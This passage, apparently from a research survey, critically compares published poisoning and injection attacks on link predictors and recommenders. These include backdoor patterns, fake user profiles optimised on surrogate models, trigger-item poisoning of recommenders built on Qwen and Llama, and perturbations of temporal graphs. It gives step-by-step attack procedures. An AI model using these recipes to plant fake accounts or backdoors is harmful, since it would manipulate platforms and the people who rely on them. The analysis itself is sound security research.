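Sharing three or four accounts with Terry would be common on the Twitter graph. If 7,500 users each followed 97 others at random, nearly 300 of them would share at least four with any given user. Real users follow people in their own circle, so even more would probably share that many with Terry. Many would also have the same score as Sammy. Zhou, Lü and Zhang (2009), in *Predicting Missing Links via Local Information*, found that formulas based only on nearest neighbours give many pairs identical scores.

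Jaccard scores rose 93-fold, against 70-fold for common neighbours. A pair's Jaccard score is a fraction of its common-neighbours score, so Jaccard could not have shown the larger lift if every pair had started at zero and Trappolini and colleagues had added the same constant to all scores. Either some pairs had neighbours in common from the start, or the two formulas handled zeros differently.

The Katz figure is less dramatic than it looks because the score can start close to zero. Suppose the damping factor is 0.005 and a single four-step path connects Sammy and Terry, contributing 0.005⁴ to the score. Eight new two-step paths add 8 × 0.005², which raises the score by a factor of about 320,000, although Sammy and Terry have gained only eight shared neighbours. Added edges never lower a Katz score, so even poorly chosen ones would tend to raise it.

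### Why Adamic-Adar rose so much more than resource allocation

Adamic-Adar and resource allocation both sum contributions from shared neighbours, but one rose 61-fold and the other 2.9-fold. They differ only in how strongly they discount popular neighbours. A shared neighbour with 1,000 connections adds 0.14 to an Adamic-Adar score but only 0.001 to a resource-allocation score. *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021) notes that the two discounts are close at low degrees but differ sharply at high ones.

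An attack that works through popular accounts would produce such a gap. Suppose Sammy and Terry share one account with 10 connections, and the attack gives them 69 more shared accounts with 363 connections each.

| Heuristic | Before | After | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common neighbours | 1 | 70 | 70× |
| Adamic-Adar | 0.43 | 12.1 | 28× |
| Resource allocation | 0.10 | 0.29 | 2.9× |

The example matches two of the reported lifts but falls well short of the reported 61 for Adamic-Adar. Raising all the degrees brings it closer, but no graph in the study has more than about 10,700 nodes, and at that limit the lift is only about 43. Popular accounts can explain the direction of the gap and much of its size. The rest probably comes from averaging over very different pairs or from the treatment of zeros.

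In the same example, an account that shares just three neighbours with Terry, each with 10 connections, has a resource-allocation score of 0.30. It still outranks Sammy, who shares 70 neighbours with Terry but scores 0.29.

### What the GNN contributed

The transfer test lacks a random baseline, which matters because random edges can raise heuristic scores without changing the GNN's prediction. On GPlus, where the average account has about 400 followers among 6,900 users, 100 random follows would give Sammy about six accounts in common with a typical user. On Citation2, the same number of random edges would give about 0.015 common neighbors. Trappolini and colleagues do not name the graph on which they measured the lifts, so readers can't tell how much of the increase to expect from chance.

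Sammy could also follow everyone Terry follows. If both follow 50 accounts and have none in common, copying Terry's list raises the number of shared accounts from 0 to 50 and the Jaccard score from 0 to 0.5. This requires 50 new edges but no fake accounts or surrogate model. A convincing test of transfer would have to show that SAVAGE does better than this rule with the same number of edges, or nearly as well with fewer.

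All eight victims were heuristics. Trappolini and colleagues trained the same type of GNN on each of their seven graphs but never computed an attack on one GNN and applied it to another. Their experiment therefore does not test whether injected accounts transfer between trained models, the case that matters most for a modern recommender.

### Injected nodes against other trained models

Much of the recent work on node injection tests node classification. *GRAPHTEXTACK* (2025), for example, attacks node classification by GNNs that draw on language models. Two other studies, however, tested injected nodes on black-box link predictors.

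*Link-Backdoor* (Zheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) plants a backdoor, a pattern that a model learns during training and that an attacker can later use to control its prediction. The pattern consists of two injected nodes and up to five edges, which connect them to each other and to a pair of unlinked nodes. The attacker adds it around some pairs in the training data and labels those pairs as linked. When the attacker attaches the same pattern to a new pair after training, the model predicts a link there too.

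Zheng and colleagues tested the attack against five GNN predictors on five graphs. When the attacker had full knowledge of the victim model, the attack flipped 83% of target pairs on average. When they optimised the pattern on one model and trained a different one on the poisoned data, the average fell by only 2.77 percentage points.

Most of this success did not depend on the surrogate. Four of the predictors were the GAE and close variants of it. On these, a random pattern of the same size flipped 68% of targets, compared with 81% for the optimised one. The fifth, Graph InfoClust (GIC), also learns which cluster each node belongs to. Against GIC, the random pattern flipped only 36% of targets, while the optimised one flipped 91%. Patterns optimised on other models did about as well against GIC as patterns optimised on GIC itself, and sometimes better. The GIC results are much stronger evidence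 of transfer than SAVAGE's lifts, because a random pattern could not have produced them.

Zheng and colleagues also trained DeepWalk and node2vec on poisoned data, and the attack flipped about 48% of targets for each. But on Cora, DeepWalk's AUC on ordinary pairs dropped from 0.87 to 0.63, so some of those flips may have happened because the predictor had become much worse overall.

Sammy also can't carry out a backdoor attack, because the attacker has to plant false links between chosen pairs in the training data and later connect fake nodes to both ends of the target pair. Zheng and colleagues, too, count a flipped prediction as a success, whatever the target's rank.

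*LiSA* (Zhang, Dai and Yoshioka, 2025) measures the attack's success by rank. The attacker injects five nodes that connect only to each other, and succeeds if at least one of them is among the target user's three highest-scoring candidates in the whole graph. *LiSA* assumes that the user then accepts all three suggestions. The attacker also wants the new link to make another GNN misclassify the user. The two aims conflict, because a fake node that resembles the user is easier to recommend but less likely to change the user's classification.

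LiSA optimises the injected nodes' features and the edges among them, using a GAE as the surrogate for link prediction. Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on a GAE and a variational GAE, with 1,000 targets per graph. Their baseline copies everything within two steps of the target and adds noise to the features, without optimisation. The table gives the share of targets for which an injected node reached the top three.

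| Graph | GAE: LiSA | GAE: copying | Variational GAE: LiSA | Variational GAE: copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 52% | 13% | 45% | 30% |
| PubMed | 82% | 62% | 77% | 64% |
| Facebook pages | 50% | 27% | 42% | 50% |
| Amazon Photo | 31% | 31% | 25% | 41% |
| Amazon Computers | 34% | 45% | 33% | 49% |

These success rates are far above chance. On Amazon Photo, five nodes placed at random in the ranking would reach the top three for about 0.2% of targets. LiSA's success rate fell by an average of 5.5 percentage points on the variational GAE, so most of its success transferred. But the two models are closely related, and on three of the five graphs, copying did better than LiSA against the variational GAE.

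However, copying needs far more nodes. On the two Amazon graphs, the copied neighbourhood exceeds 10% of the original graph, which for Photo means more than 765 fake nodes instead of five. The surrogate's main advantage there was that it needed fewer fake nodes. On the sparser Cora and PubMed graphs, where copying needs fewer nodes than on the Amazon graphs, LiSA also had the higher success rate against both models.

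LiSA depends on a recommender that compares node features. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, optimising only the edges among the injected nodes did not improve the attack, whereas optimising only their features achieved part of its effect. The injected nodes have no path to the rest of the graph, so they share no neighbours with the target. Common neighbours, Jaccard, Adamic-Adar, resource allocation and Katz would all score them zero. Preferential attachment would give them a positive score, but they have at most four edges each, so they would rank low on the Amazon graphs, where the average degree is above 30.

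## Fake user profiles that carry over between recommender models

LiSA's isolated nodes can't promote anything on a recommender that relies on who bought or watched what. To poison that kind of recommender, an attacker registers fake users and gives each one a history containing the target item and some ordinary items.

In the user-item graph, a fake profile adds a three-edge path to the target from every real user who shares one of its ordinary items. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) study such profiles in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, using a version of the MovieLens-1M film dataset in which the average film has 70 likes. A fake profile with five target films and 33 of average popularity adds about 2,300 of these paths to each target. Most recommenders learn from such paths in some way, so a profile that works on one has a fair chance of working on others.

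Xie and colleagues tested five recommenders. All of them give every user and item a vector and score a pair by the inner product, but they learn the vectors differently:

- **WRMF** (weighted regularised matrix factorisation) fits the scores to 1 for recorded interactions and 0 for all other pairs, with more weight on the recorded ones.
- **BPR** (Bayesian personalised ranking) learns from comparisons. For each user, an item they chose should score higher than one they did not.
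- **LightGCN**, which He, Deng and colleagues introduced in *LightGCN* (2020), mixes each node's vector with those of its neighbours before scoring. It is a GCN without the non-linear functions and weight matrices, as Kapralova, Pantea and Blahovici (2023) explain in *LightGCN: Evaluated and Enhanced*.
- **SGL** adds a training task to LightGCN that rewards similar vectors for the same node in two altered copies of the graph.
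- **SimGCL** has a similar task but adds noise to the vectors instead of altering the graph.

### Computing profiles through the surrogate's training

The attacker has to choose the 33 ordinary films in each profile. As with node embeddings, this is a two-level problem. Tang, Wen and Wang (2020) approached it in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* by differentiating through the training of a surrogate model. Later papers call their attack RevAdv.

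The surrogate is WRMF. If p(u) is a user's vector and q(i) is an item's, the score is r(u, i) = p(u) · q(i). To promote a target t, the attacker minimises

L_atk = −(sum over real users u) ln [ exp r(u, t) / (sum over items i) exp r(u, i) ],

which falls as the target's score rises relative to those of the other items.

The fake profiles do not appear in this formula. They affect L_atk only by changing the vectors during training, and Tang and colleagues point out that earlier attacks left this effect out of the gradient. Suppose a fake user with vector f has clicked on the target. Leaving aside the penalty on long vectors, a training step changes the target's vector to

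q(t) + 2·η·w·(1 − f · q(t)) · f,

where η is the step size and w is the weight of a recorded click. While f · q(t) is below 1, this moves the target towards the fake user. Training also moves the fake user towards the ordinary items in its profile. If many real users like those items, the target ends up closer to those users as well.

RevAdv repeats four steps:

1. Train WRMF from scratch on the real and fake profiles, and store the vectors from the last part of training.
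2. Compute L_atk for the real users.
3. Work backwards through the stored training steps to find how each entry of each fake profile affected L_atk.
4. Change the profiles in the direction that lowers L_atk, round every entry to 0 or 1, and return to step 1.

Storing every training step takes a lot of memory, but storing only a few weakens the attack. On a small synthetic dataset, the target item reached an HR@10 of 0.57 when Tang and colleagues backpropagated through all 100 steps, and 0.37 when they used only 5% of them. On real data they used the last 10%.

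To test transfer, they computed 131 fake users on WRMF for Gowalla, which records about 13,100 people's visits to 14,000 venues, and then trained six models on the poisoned data. The table gives HR@50 (%) before and after the attack for sets of five target venues. Popular targets come from the most-visited 5% of venues, and unpopular ones from the bottom half.

| Victim | Basis of the score | Popular targets | Unpopular targets |
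|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF (the surrogate) | Inner product of two vectors | 10.1 → 14.1 | 0.05 → 1.83 |
| ItemAE | Neural network that reconstructs each item's users | 10.4 → 12.7 | 0.05 → 1.39 |
| NCF | Neural network applied to user and item vectors | 11.8 → 12.5 | 0.18 → 1.75 |
| Mult-VAE | Neural network that reconstructs each user's items | 9.6 → 16.8 | 0.25 → 1.14 |
| CML | Distance between two vectors | 11.6 → 16.0 | 0.19 → 1.74 |
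| ItemCF | Overlap between items' users | 15.0 → 25.5 | 0.69 → 1.94 |

Similarity of design was a poor guide to transfer. Popular targets gained the most on ItemCF, which has no vectors, and the least on NCF, which is closer in design to WRMF. ItemCF recommends items that share users with the items a person already likes, and every fake profile adds directly to that overlap. These figures include no simple rule for comparison, so they don't show how much of the effect came from the surrogate.

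### Optimising against the worst nearby model

RevAdv fits its profiles to one trained WRMF. Xie and colleagues argue that such profiles overfit the surrogate, meaning that they exploit details of it that other models don't share. Their method, SharpAP, optimises the profiles for the worst model in a small region around the surrogate, which is the one on which the attack does least well. The objective has three levels:

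min over fake profiles [ max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of L_atk(θ* + Δ) ],

where θ* minimises the training loss on the real and fake profiles together.

Here θ* stands for all the surrogate's trained vectors, Δ is a change to them, and ε is the largest change allowed. Training is the innermost level, the search for the worst Δ comes next, and the choice of profiles is the outermost. One iteration goes as follows:

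1. Train WRMF on the real profiles and the current fake ones to get θ*.
2. Compute g, the gradient of the attack loss with respect to θ*, and set Δ = ε · g/‖g‖. This is the most harmful change of size ε if the loss is roughly linear nearby.
3. Compute the gradient of the attack loss with respect to the fake profiles, using θ* + Δ instead of θ*.
4. Change the profiles in the direction that lowers the loss. In each profile, keep the N entries with the highest values as clicks and drop the rest.

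For example, suppose one set of profiles gives an attack loss of 2.00 on the surrogate with a gradient of length 6, and another gives 2.10 with a gradient of length 2. RevAdv would choose the first set because its loss is lower. With ε = 0.05, the worst nearby losses are about 2.00 + 0.05 × 6 = 2.30 and 2.10 + 0.05 × 2 = 2.20, so SharpAP would choose the second set. That set is less effective on the surrogate, but its loss depends less on the surrogate's exact parameters.

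The extra step is cheap. On MovieLens-1M, it increased RevAdv's running time from 465 to 483 seconds.

### What SharpAP added

Xie and colleagues tested the attack on MovieLens-1M (6,014 users and 3,232 films), Gowalla (13,149 users and 14,007 venues) and Amazon-book (52,643 users and 91,599 books). They added 1% as many fake users as real ones, or about 60, 131 and 526. Each fake profile was as long as the average real one. The attacker knew all the real interactions but not the victim model. In each of ten runs, the attacker promoted five randomly chosen items.

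The table gives HR@20 in per cent on clean data, after RevAdv, and after RevAdv with SharpAP, in that order.

| Victim | MovieLens-1M | Gowalla | Amazon-book |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF (the surrogate) | 6.14 → 7.43 → 7.83 | 1.19 → 1.35 → 1.42 | 0.162 → 0.182 → 0.193 |
| BPR | 2.94 → 3.33 → 4.34 | 1.45 → 1.60 → 1.89 | 0.116 → 0.125 → 0.140 |
| LightGCN | 4.17 → 4.91 → 6.42 | 0.99 → 1.65 → 2.13 | 0.158 → 0.170 → 0.188 |
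| SGL | 1.71 → 1.96 → 2.29 | 0.97 → 1.61 → 1.93 | 0.209 → 0.220 → 0.240 |
| SimGCL | 1.52 → 2.03 → 2.34 | 1.10 → 1.44 → 1.62 | 0.162 → 0.214 → 0.235 |

Fake profiles computed on WRMF raised the hit ratio on all four other models, including the three graph recommenders. On MovieLens-1M with LightGCN, about 251 users saw a target item before the attack, 295 after RevAdv and 386 after SharpAP. This gap between SharpAP and RevAdv is about five times the standard deviation between runs, so it is unlikely to be noise.

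The attack was much less efficient on the largest dataset. On Amazon-book, 526 fake accounts got a target item recommended to only about 16 more LightGCN users, even with SharpAP.

The next table separates RevAdv's gain over clean data from SharpAP's further gain over RevAdv.

| Victim | MovieLens-1M: RevAdv | SharpAP | Gowalla: RevAdv | SharpAP | Amazon-book: RevAdv | SharpAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
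| WRMF | +21% | +5% | +13% | +5% | +13% | +6% |
| BPR | +13% | +30% | +10% | +18% | +8% | +12% |
| LightGCN | +18% | +31% | +67% | +29% | +8% | +11% |
| SGL | +15% | +17% | +66% | +20% | +5% | +9% |
| SimGCL | +34% | +15% | +31% | +13% | +32% | +10% |

Xie and colleagues write that SharpAP, when built on RevAdv, raises HR@20 by 48% on BPR and 27% on WRMF. These figures match the gains over clean data on MovieLens-1M, so they include the effect of RevAdv alone. The gains over RevAdv are 30% on BPR and 5% on WRMF.

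Xie and colleagues also added SharpAP to four gradient-based attacks other than RevAdv, and it raised HR@20 in all 75 combinations of attack, victim and dataset.

### Do ordinary attacks overfit the surrogate?

Xie and colleagues support their argument about overfitting with results on MovieLens-1M, where RevAdv raised HR@10 by 32% on WRMF but by only 16% to 22% on BPR, LightGCN and SGL. The HR@20 results on all three datasets are less consistent. HR@20 always rose less on BPR than on WRMF, as the argument predicts, but it always rose more on SimGCL. On Gowalla, RevAdv raised HR@20 by 13% on WRMF and by about 67% on LightGCN. HR@20 rose more on a hidden model than on the surrogate in 5 of 12 cases.

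Part of LightGCN's large gain on Gowalla did not depend on the surrogate. Xie and colleagues also tried a rule that fills 10% of each profile with the most popular items and the rest at random. It raised LightGCN's HR@20 from 0.99% to 1.32%, half as much as RevAdv did. On MovieLens-1M, the same rule raised LightGCN's HR@20 only from 4.17% to 4.18%. RevAdv beat the rule on every model and dataset, so the surrogate contributed something that transferred. This is stronger evidence than most link-prediction experiments provide, because few of them test a simple rule on the hidden models.

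SharpAP's further gains fit the overfitting argument better. With RevAdv as the base attack, the gains were smallest on WRMF for all three datasets. If SharpAP merely made the search stronger, the gains on WRMF should have been about as large as those on the other models. This pattern doesn't always hold with other attacks. When Xie and colleagues added SharpAP to the DADA attack on Gowalla, the gain was 16% on WRMF and only 8% on LightGCN.

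They also reversed the roles on MovieLens-1M by computing the profiles on LightGCN. The table compares HR@20 in per cent for the two surrogates.

| Victim | Clean | RevAdv on WRMF | RevAdv on LightGCN | SharpAP on WRMF | SharpAP on LightGCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | 6.14 | 7.43 | 7.03 | 7.83 | 7.83 |
| BPR | 2.94 | 3.33 | 3.11 | 4.34 | 4.34 |
| LightGCN | 4.17 | 4.91 | 5.32 | 6.42 | 6.08 |
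| SGL | 1.71 | 1.96 | 1.82 | 2.29 | 2.14 |

Without SharpAP, the results look like overfitting. When LightGCN was the surrogate, RevAdv worked better on LightGCN but worse on the other three models. Xie and colleagues suggest that profiles computed on LightGCN exploit patterns in longer paths that other models don't use. That can't be the whole explanation, because SGL is built on LightGCN and uses the same paths, yet profiles computed on WRMF transferred to SGL better than those computed on LightGCN.

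With SharpAP, attacks on LightGCN reached 6.42% when WRMF was the surrogate and 6.08% when LightGCN was. WRMF was also the better surrogate with all five base attacks. An attacker who learned that the victim was LightGCN would therefore have done slightly worse by switching to a LightGCN surrogate.

SharpAP's hit ratios on WRMF and BPR need checking because they are identical for the two surrogates to four decimal places, as are its scores on a second ranking measure. A copying error seems more likely than a coincidence. The table omits SimGCL because its clean hit ratio is 1.52% in one experiment and 2.42% in the other, although the clean data should be the same.

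### A bound that assumes similar parameters

Xie and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for SharpAP's success. Let θᵥ be the victim's parameters. If they lie within a distance ε of the surrogate's, then

L_atk(θᵥ) ≤ L_atk(θ*) + ε · ‖g‖ + C · ε²/2,

where C limits how quickly the gradient can change. RevAdv reduces only the first term on the right. The worst loss that SharpAP looks for is approximately the sum of the first two terms, so SharpAP reduces both.

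The mathematics is sound, but the result depends on the two models having similar parameters. Xie and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because recommenders learn from the same interactions and place users and items in a common space. However, the scores depend only on inner products, and rotating all the vectors together leaves these unchanged. For example, rotating p = (1, 0) and q = (0.6, 0.8) by 90 degrees gives p = (0, 1) and q = (−0.8, 0.6). Each vector moves by 1.41, but their inner product is still 0.6, so the model makes the same recommendations.

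A rotation also leaves WRMF's training loss unchanged, because it preserves the lengths of the vectors as well. Two training runs on the same data can therefore end at different rotations of the same solution. With 60 fake users, WRMF has 9,306 vectors on MovieLens-1M. If each has length 1, a 90-degree rotation moves the parameters by a total distance of about 136, whereas Xie and colleagues set ε to 0.05.

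Rotating the victim's vectors as close as possible to the surrogate's before measuring the distance would solve this part of the problem. The bound holds for this aligned distance because the attack loss also depends only on inner products. For LightGCN, the comparison would have to use the vectors after mixing, because those determine its scores. Xie and colleagues do not report an aligned distance for any victim.

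Alignment probably would not bring the victims within ε, though. A total distance of 0.05 spread over 9,306 vectors of length 1 allows each to move by only about 0.0005, and models trained on different losses almost certainly differ by more than that. The bound therefore explains why a flatter attack loss helps against nearly identical models, but not the measured transfer to BPR or LightGCN. A looser explanation is that the perturbation steers the search away from profiles that work only with one exact set of vectors. This is consistent with SharpAP working best at a moderate ε and its advantage fading when ε was very small.

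### Popular and unpopular targets

Tang et al. and Xie et al. both report that unpopular items are harder to promote, which is generally true when measured by the number of users reached. For target films among the most popular 20% on MovieLens-1M, SharpAP raised HR@20 on LightGCN from 8.13% to 13.26%, or about 309 more users. For target films among the other 80%, it raised HR@20 from 0.46% to 0.88%, or about 25 more users for 60 fake accounts.

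The unpopular films gained more in relative terms, 91% against 63% for the popular ones. The gap is wider in Tang and colleagues' results on WRMF, where the hit ratio rose about 37-fold for unpopular venues and by 39% for popular ones. On NCF, the unpopular venues gained more even in absolute terms, by 1.6 percentage points against 0.8.

Tang and colleagues suggest that unpopular items are harder to promote because their vectors lie farther from those of normal users. The cut-off at the top 20 or 50 probably matters too, because a popular film already ranks just below it for many users, so a small rise in its score puts it on many lists.

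The popularity of the target films probably explains much of SharpAP's main results. Each user's list on MovieLens-1M contains 20 of the 3,232 films, so five randomly chosen films should appear, on average, on at most 3.1% of lists. Before the attack, the targets appeared on 6.1% of WRMF's lists and 4.2% of LightGCN's, so the random draws must have included more popular films than usual. A seller with an unknown product, who has the most reason to attack, should expect a much smaller effect than in the main results.

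Xie and colleagues also tried promoting films to women but not to men, and measured the gap in HR@10 between the two groups. For unpopular films on WRMF, the gap was 0.14 percentage points with RevAdv and 1.05 with SharpAP, which they describe as a 600% improvement. On LightGCN, the hidden model, the gap was 0.39 points with RevAdv and 0.75 with SharpAP. Targeting a group therefore also transferred, but SharpAP's advantage in points was less than half as large on LightGCN as on WRMF.

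### Promoting an easier item first

A budget of 1% is not small on a real platform. With a million users, it means 10,000 fake accounts. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IndirectAD*, tested Tang and colleagues' attack with a tenth of that budget and found that it had almost no effect. Their own attack promotes the target indirectly, through a trigger item that users are more likely to accept:

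1. Train a WRMF surrogate on half of the data.
2. For each candidate item, take one step of an attack that promotes it. Choose the item whose attack loss falls the most as the trigger.
3. Put both the trigger and the target in every fake profile.
4. Optimise the rest of each profile to promote the two items together, with equal weight on each.

The recommender learns that people who like the trigger also like the target, so the target benefits when the trigger rises. The victim models were trained on the full dataset, so the attack must transfer to unseen data as well as to different models. The table gives HR@20 (%) on Amazon Books for a group of users with similar tastes.

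| Attack | WRMF | ItemAE | Mult-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tang and colleagues, 0.1% fake users | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| IndirectAD, 0.1% fake users | 1.14 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| IndirectAD, 0.05% fake users | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.48 |

IndirectAD kept two thirds of its effect on the hidden models at the higher budget, but it reached very few users. All the exact percentages are multiples of 1/1,050, so the group probably had about 1,050 members. In that case, the ten fake accounts at the 0.1% budget reached 12 users on WRMF and 8 on each of the other two models. The five accounts at 0.05% reached 4 users on WRMF and 1 and 5 on the others. These counts show that the attack can transfer, but they are too small to show which model is more vulnerable.

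Mao and colleagues attribute the transfer to the data rather than the models. WRMF, ItemAE and Mult-VAE have different designs, but all three learn which items occur together in users' histories, and the fake profiles change those co-occurrences. The same explanation fits Tang and colleagues' result on ItemCF, which uses little besides co-occurrence. It is also a more natural explanation than similar parameters for why profiles computed on WRMF work on LightGCN.

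The attack still worked when Mao and colleagues chose the trigger less carefully, by picking the item that ranked much higher among the target group than among other users. HR@20 reached 0.53% on WRMF, 0.50% on ItemAE and 0.26% on Mult-VAE. Triggers chosen with the surrogate did better on all three models, but a good part of the effect came from pairing the target with an item the group already liked.

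### Generative recommenders

Some newer recommenders, called generative recommenders, represent each item as a short code of several tokens. A language model generates the code of the next item from the codes in the user's history, instead of scoring a fixed list of candidates. These recommenders learn from the order of items as well as from which items occur together.

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *AlignPoison*, tested whether an existing attack, DDSP, works on them. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2025) introduced DDSP in *Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack on Sequential Recommendation*. It targets sequential recommenders, which predict a user's next item from the order of the earlier ones. DDSP trains a surrogate model on the histories users have made public and uses it to generate fake histories one item at a time. It promotes the target item while trying to keep the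 items users really like high in the ranking, and it avoids repeating the target too often.

Zhang and colleagues added fake histories to the training data of a recommender built on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. In some versions, they placed a popular trigger item directly before the target. They then measured the increase in the share of real histories ending with the trigger for which the target appeared in the top ten recommendations. The targets came from the least popular 20% of items. The table gives the increase in percentage points when 1% of the histories were fake. Industrial and Office are sets of Amazon products, and MicroLens contains short videos.

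| Fake histories | Industrial | Office | MicroLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, then the target | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| DDSP | 2.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Random items, then the trigger and the target | 43.3 | 33.5 | 9.8 |
| DDSP, then the trigger and the target | 43.9 | 11.9 | 6.9 |
| AlignPoison | 52.4 | 33.9 | 23.0 |

DDSP on its own hardly transferred. Adding the trigger produced a large effect, but random items with the same trigger did about as well on Industrial and better on the other two datasets, so the surrogate contributed little or nothing. The trigger probably helps because a generative recommender learns what tends to follow a particular item. Histories that place the target after many different items link it only weakly to each one, whereas a fixed trigger concentrates that link.

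The large increases apply only to users who have just interacted with the trigger, so they aren't comparable with HR@20 over all users. Many of the Industrial figures are multiples of 1/75, which suggests that the test used about 75 histories. Differences of one or two points there mean little, but the effect of the trigger is far too large to be sampling error.

AlignPoison did best on all three datasets, though on Office it barely beat random items with a trigger. It first queries the hidden recommender to find items that often lead to the trigger, so its advantage does not come from transfer. The random histories use no information from any model, but with 0.5% fake histories on MicroLens, they raised the target's hit rate by 11.3 points on the Qwen recommender and by 13.6 points on one built on Llama-3.2-1B. This kind of attack worked on both models with a popular item and a few fake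 histories, without a surrogate.

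## Dynamic graphs and attackers who can query the hidden model

AlignPoison queries the hidden recommender before it composes any fake histories. Most of the other attacks so far are pure transfer, in which the attacker never sees the victim's output. SharpAP, for instance, uses no queries. But a recommender shows its output to anyone with an account, and an attacker can use that output in at least three ways:

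- Check finished perturbations. GraphAttacker produces 20 altered graphs per target, so 20 queries would show which of them fool the victim.
- Search on the victim itself, by changing an edge, reading the new prediction and keeping the changes that help.
- Train a surrogate to imitate the victim's answers, then compute the attack on this copy.

An attacker who searches for perturbations by querying the victim model directly needs no surrogate, so the attack's success is not evidence of transfer. If the attacker instead trains a copy of the victim and attacks the copy, success still depends on the perturbations transferring to the victim.

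### What changes when the graph has a timeline

Link predictors for dynamic graphs learn from the order in which links appear. Some take a series of snapshots as input, such as one graph per day. Others take a continuous stream of interactions (u, v, t), where nodes u and v interact at time t. Both kinds predict the next interactions.

A common model for streams, the temporal graph network (TGN), keeps a memory vector s(u) for each node. When u and v interact, TGN updates it:

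s(u) ← GRU(s(u), [s(u), s(v), time since u last interacted])

The GRU is a small neural network that learns how much of the old memory to keep. The memory of v changes in the same way, so one fake interaction alters both nodes, and both can pass the change on to the nodes they interact with next. The effect fades with further interactions. If each one preserved 80% of a node's old memory, about 11% of the effect would remain after ten.

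*LoReTTA* (Pal, Bachina and colleagues, 2025) lists this dilution among the reasons attacks designed for static graphs work poorly on dynamic ones. The attacker must also decide when to act as well as where, and can't see the interactions that will follow.

### Transfer between temporal models

The first attack designed to poison continuous streams was probably T-SPEAR, which Lee, Lee and Shin (2023), in *Spear and Shield*, computed on a TGN surrogate without any queries:

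1. Train TGN on the recorded interactions and divide the stream into batches of 600.
2. For each batch, draw the times of the fake interactions from the distribution of real ones.
3. Score all pairs of nodes that were active in the previous batch, and choose pairs with low scores. An assignment algorithm spreads the choices so that no node suddenly becomes busy.
4. Insert the fake interactions and train the victim on the altered stream.

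T-SPEAR therefore optimises who interacts but not when. It draws the times at random so that the fake interactions blend in.

Lee and colleagues tested T-SPEAR on four models. JODIE also has a memory, TGAT uses attention over past neighbours instead, and DySAT reads snapshots. The table compares T-SPEAR with random additions and with a rule that joins nodes of low PageRank. The MOOC dataset records students' use of online course units, and the Bitcoin dataset records trust ratings between traders. Scores are mean reciprocal rank (MRR) multiplied by 100. The model ranks each real interaction against 100 random alternatives, and MRR averages the results, counting first place as 1, second as 1/2, third as 1/3 and so on.

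| Victim | MOOC: clean | Random | Low PageRank | T-SPEAR | Bitcoin: clean | Random | Low PageRank | T-SPEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGN (the surrogate's type) | 61.8 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 48.2 | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.2 | 45.2 |
| JODIE | 37.4 | 23.8 | 26.6 | 22.8 | 34.6 | 31.4 | 27.9 | 28.9 |
| TGAT | 11.8 | 10.2 | 9.6 | 9.3 | 21.8 | 18.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 |
| DySAT | 18.4 | 14.5 | 14.4 | 14.3 | 84.7 | 79.0 | 79.0 | 78.8 |

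T-SPEAR lowered the MRR on every hidden model, and Lee and colleagues conclude that it transfers, but most of the damage did not require a surrogate. Over all four graphs, the MRR fell by 18.9% on average under T-SPEAR, 16.4% under the PageRank rule and 14.7% under random additions. On MOOC, T-SPEAR beat random additions by 7.2 points on TGN but by only 0.2 to 1.0 points on the other three models. On Bitcoin, the PageRank rule harmed both JODIE and TGAT more than T-SPEAR did.

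The attack budget was 30% of all interactions, or about 47,000 fake edits on a Wikipedia graph, which helps explain why random additions did so well. The attacker also inserted fake interactions into the validation and test periods, so the victim models were still receiving them during the test.

Lee and colleagues argue that attacks hurt models with a memory more because unlikely interactions distort that memory. The results on these two graphs are mixed. On MOOC, JODIE lost the most (39%), but TGN lost about as much as the two models without a memory. On Bitcoin, TGAT lost the most (22%) and TGN the least (6%).

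### Newer attacks, with and without a surrogate

The more recent High Impact Attack (HIA), from *Leveraging Vulnerabilities in Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Strategic High-Impact Assaults* (Jeon, Li and colleagues, 2025), transferred better. It also uses a TGN surrogate, but it deletes interactions as well as adding them. It first ranks nodes by how fast they are gaining links, how many shortest paths run through them and how many links they have in their own community. It then changes the interactions of important nodes, deleting those that the surrogate scores as likely and adding ones that it scores as unlikely. The next table gives the fall in MRR for each victim, averaged over the paper's five graphs, again with a budget of 30%.

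| Victim | Random | T-SPEAR | HIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TGN (the surrogate's type) | 14% | 21% | 35% |
| JODIE | 17% | 29% | 40% |
| TGAT | 14% | 25% | 36% |
| DySAT | 14% | 20% | 31% |

HIA harmed the other models about as much as it harmed TGN. Its lead over T-SPEAR comes only partly from deleting interactions. On Wikipedia with TGN, a version of HIA that only added interactions lowered the MRR from 80.5 to 52.5, whereas T-SPEAR lowered it to 60.0.

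Some of the comparison figures look unreliable, though. For JODIE on Reddit, the clean score and the scores under five older attacks are identical to those Lee and colleagues reported for JODIE on MOOC. On Wikipedia, Jeon and colleagues give the same scores as Lee and colleagues for three simple rules against TGN, but report a random baseline six points weaker. HIA's lead over random changes may therefore be smaller than it appears.

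LoReTTA attacks without a surrogate or queries. It removes interactions that rank as important on a simple measure, and replaces each with an interaction between two recently active nodes that had never interacted, while keeping the nodes' degrees about the same. At a 30% budget, it lowered the MRR by 29% on average across four models and four graphs. Pal and colleagues also restricted T-SPEAR to the training data for a fair comparison, and LoReTTA usually did more damage. They did not compare LoReTTA with HIA.

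One version of LoReTTA computes a PageRank that respects the order of interactions, then removes interactions at the moments when the nodes' scores shift most. On Wikipedia, this reduced TGN's MRR from 80.5 to between 57 and 59, depending on how much of the training data the attacker could see. Removing interactions at random, with the same replacement method, reduced it to about 63, so timing accounted for four to five points. On this graph, attacks that only removed interactions did about as much damage as LoReTTA or slightly more, and Pal and colleagues think the replacements partly offset the harm from the removals. On UCI, a network of student messages, timing made no clear difference.

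### Searching on the victim with a few thousand queries

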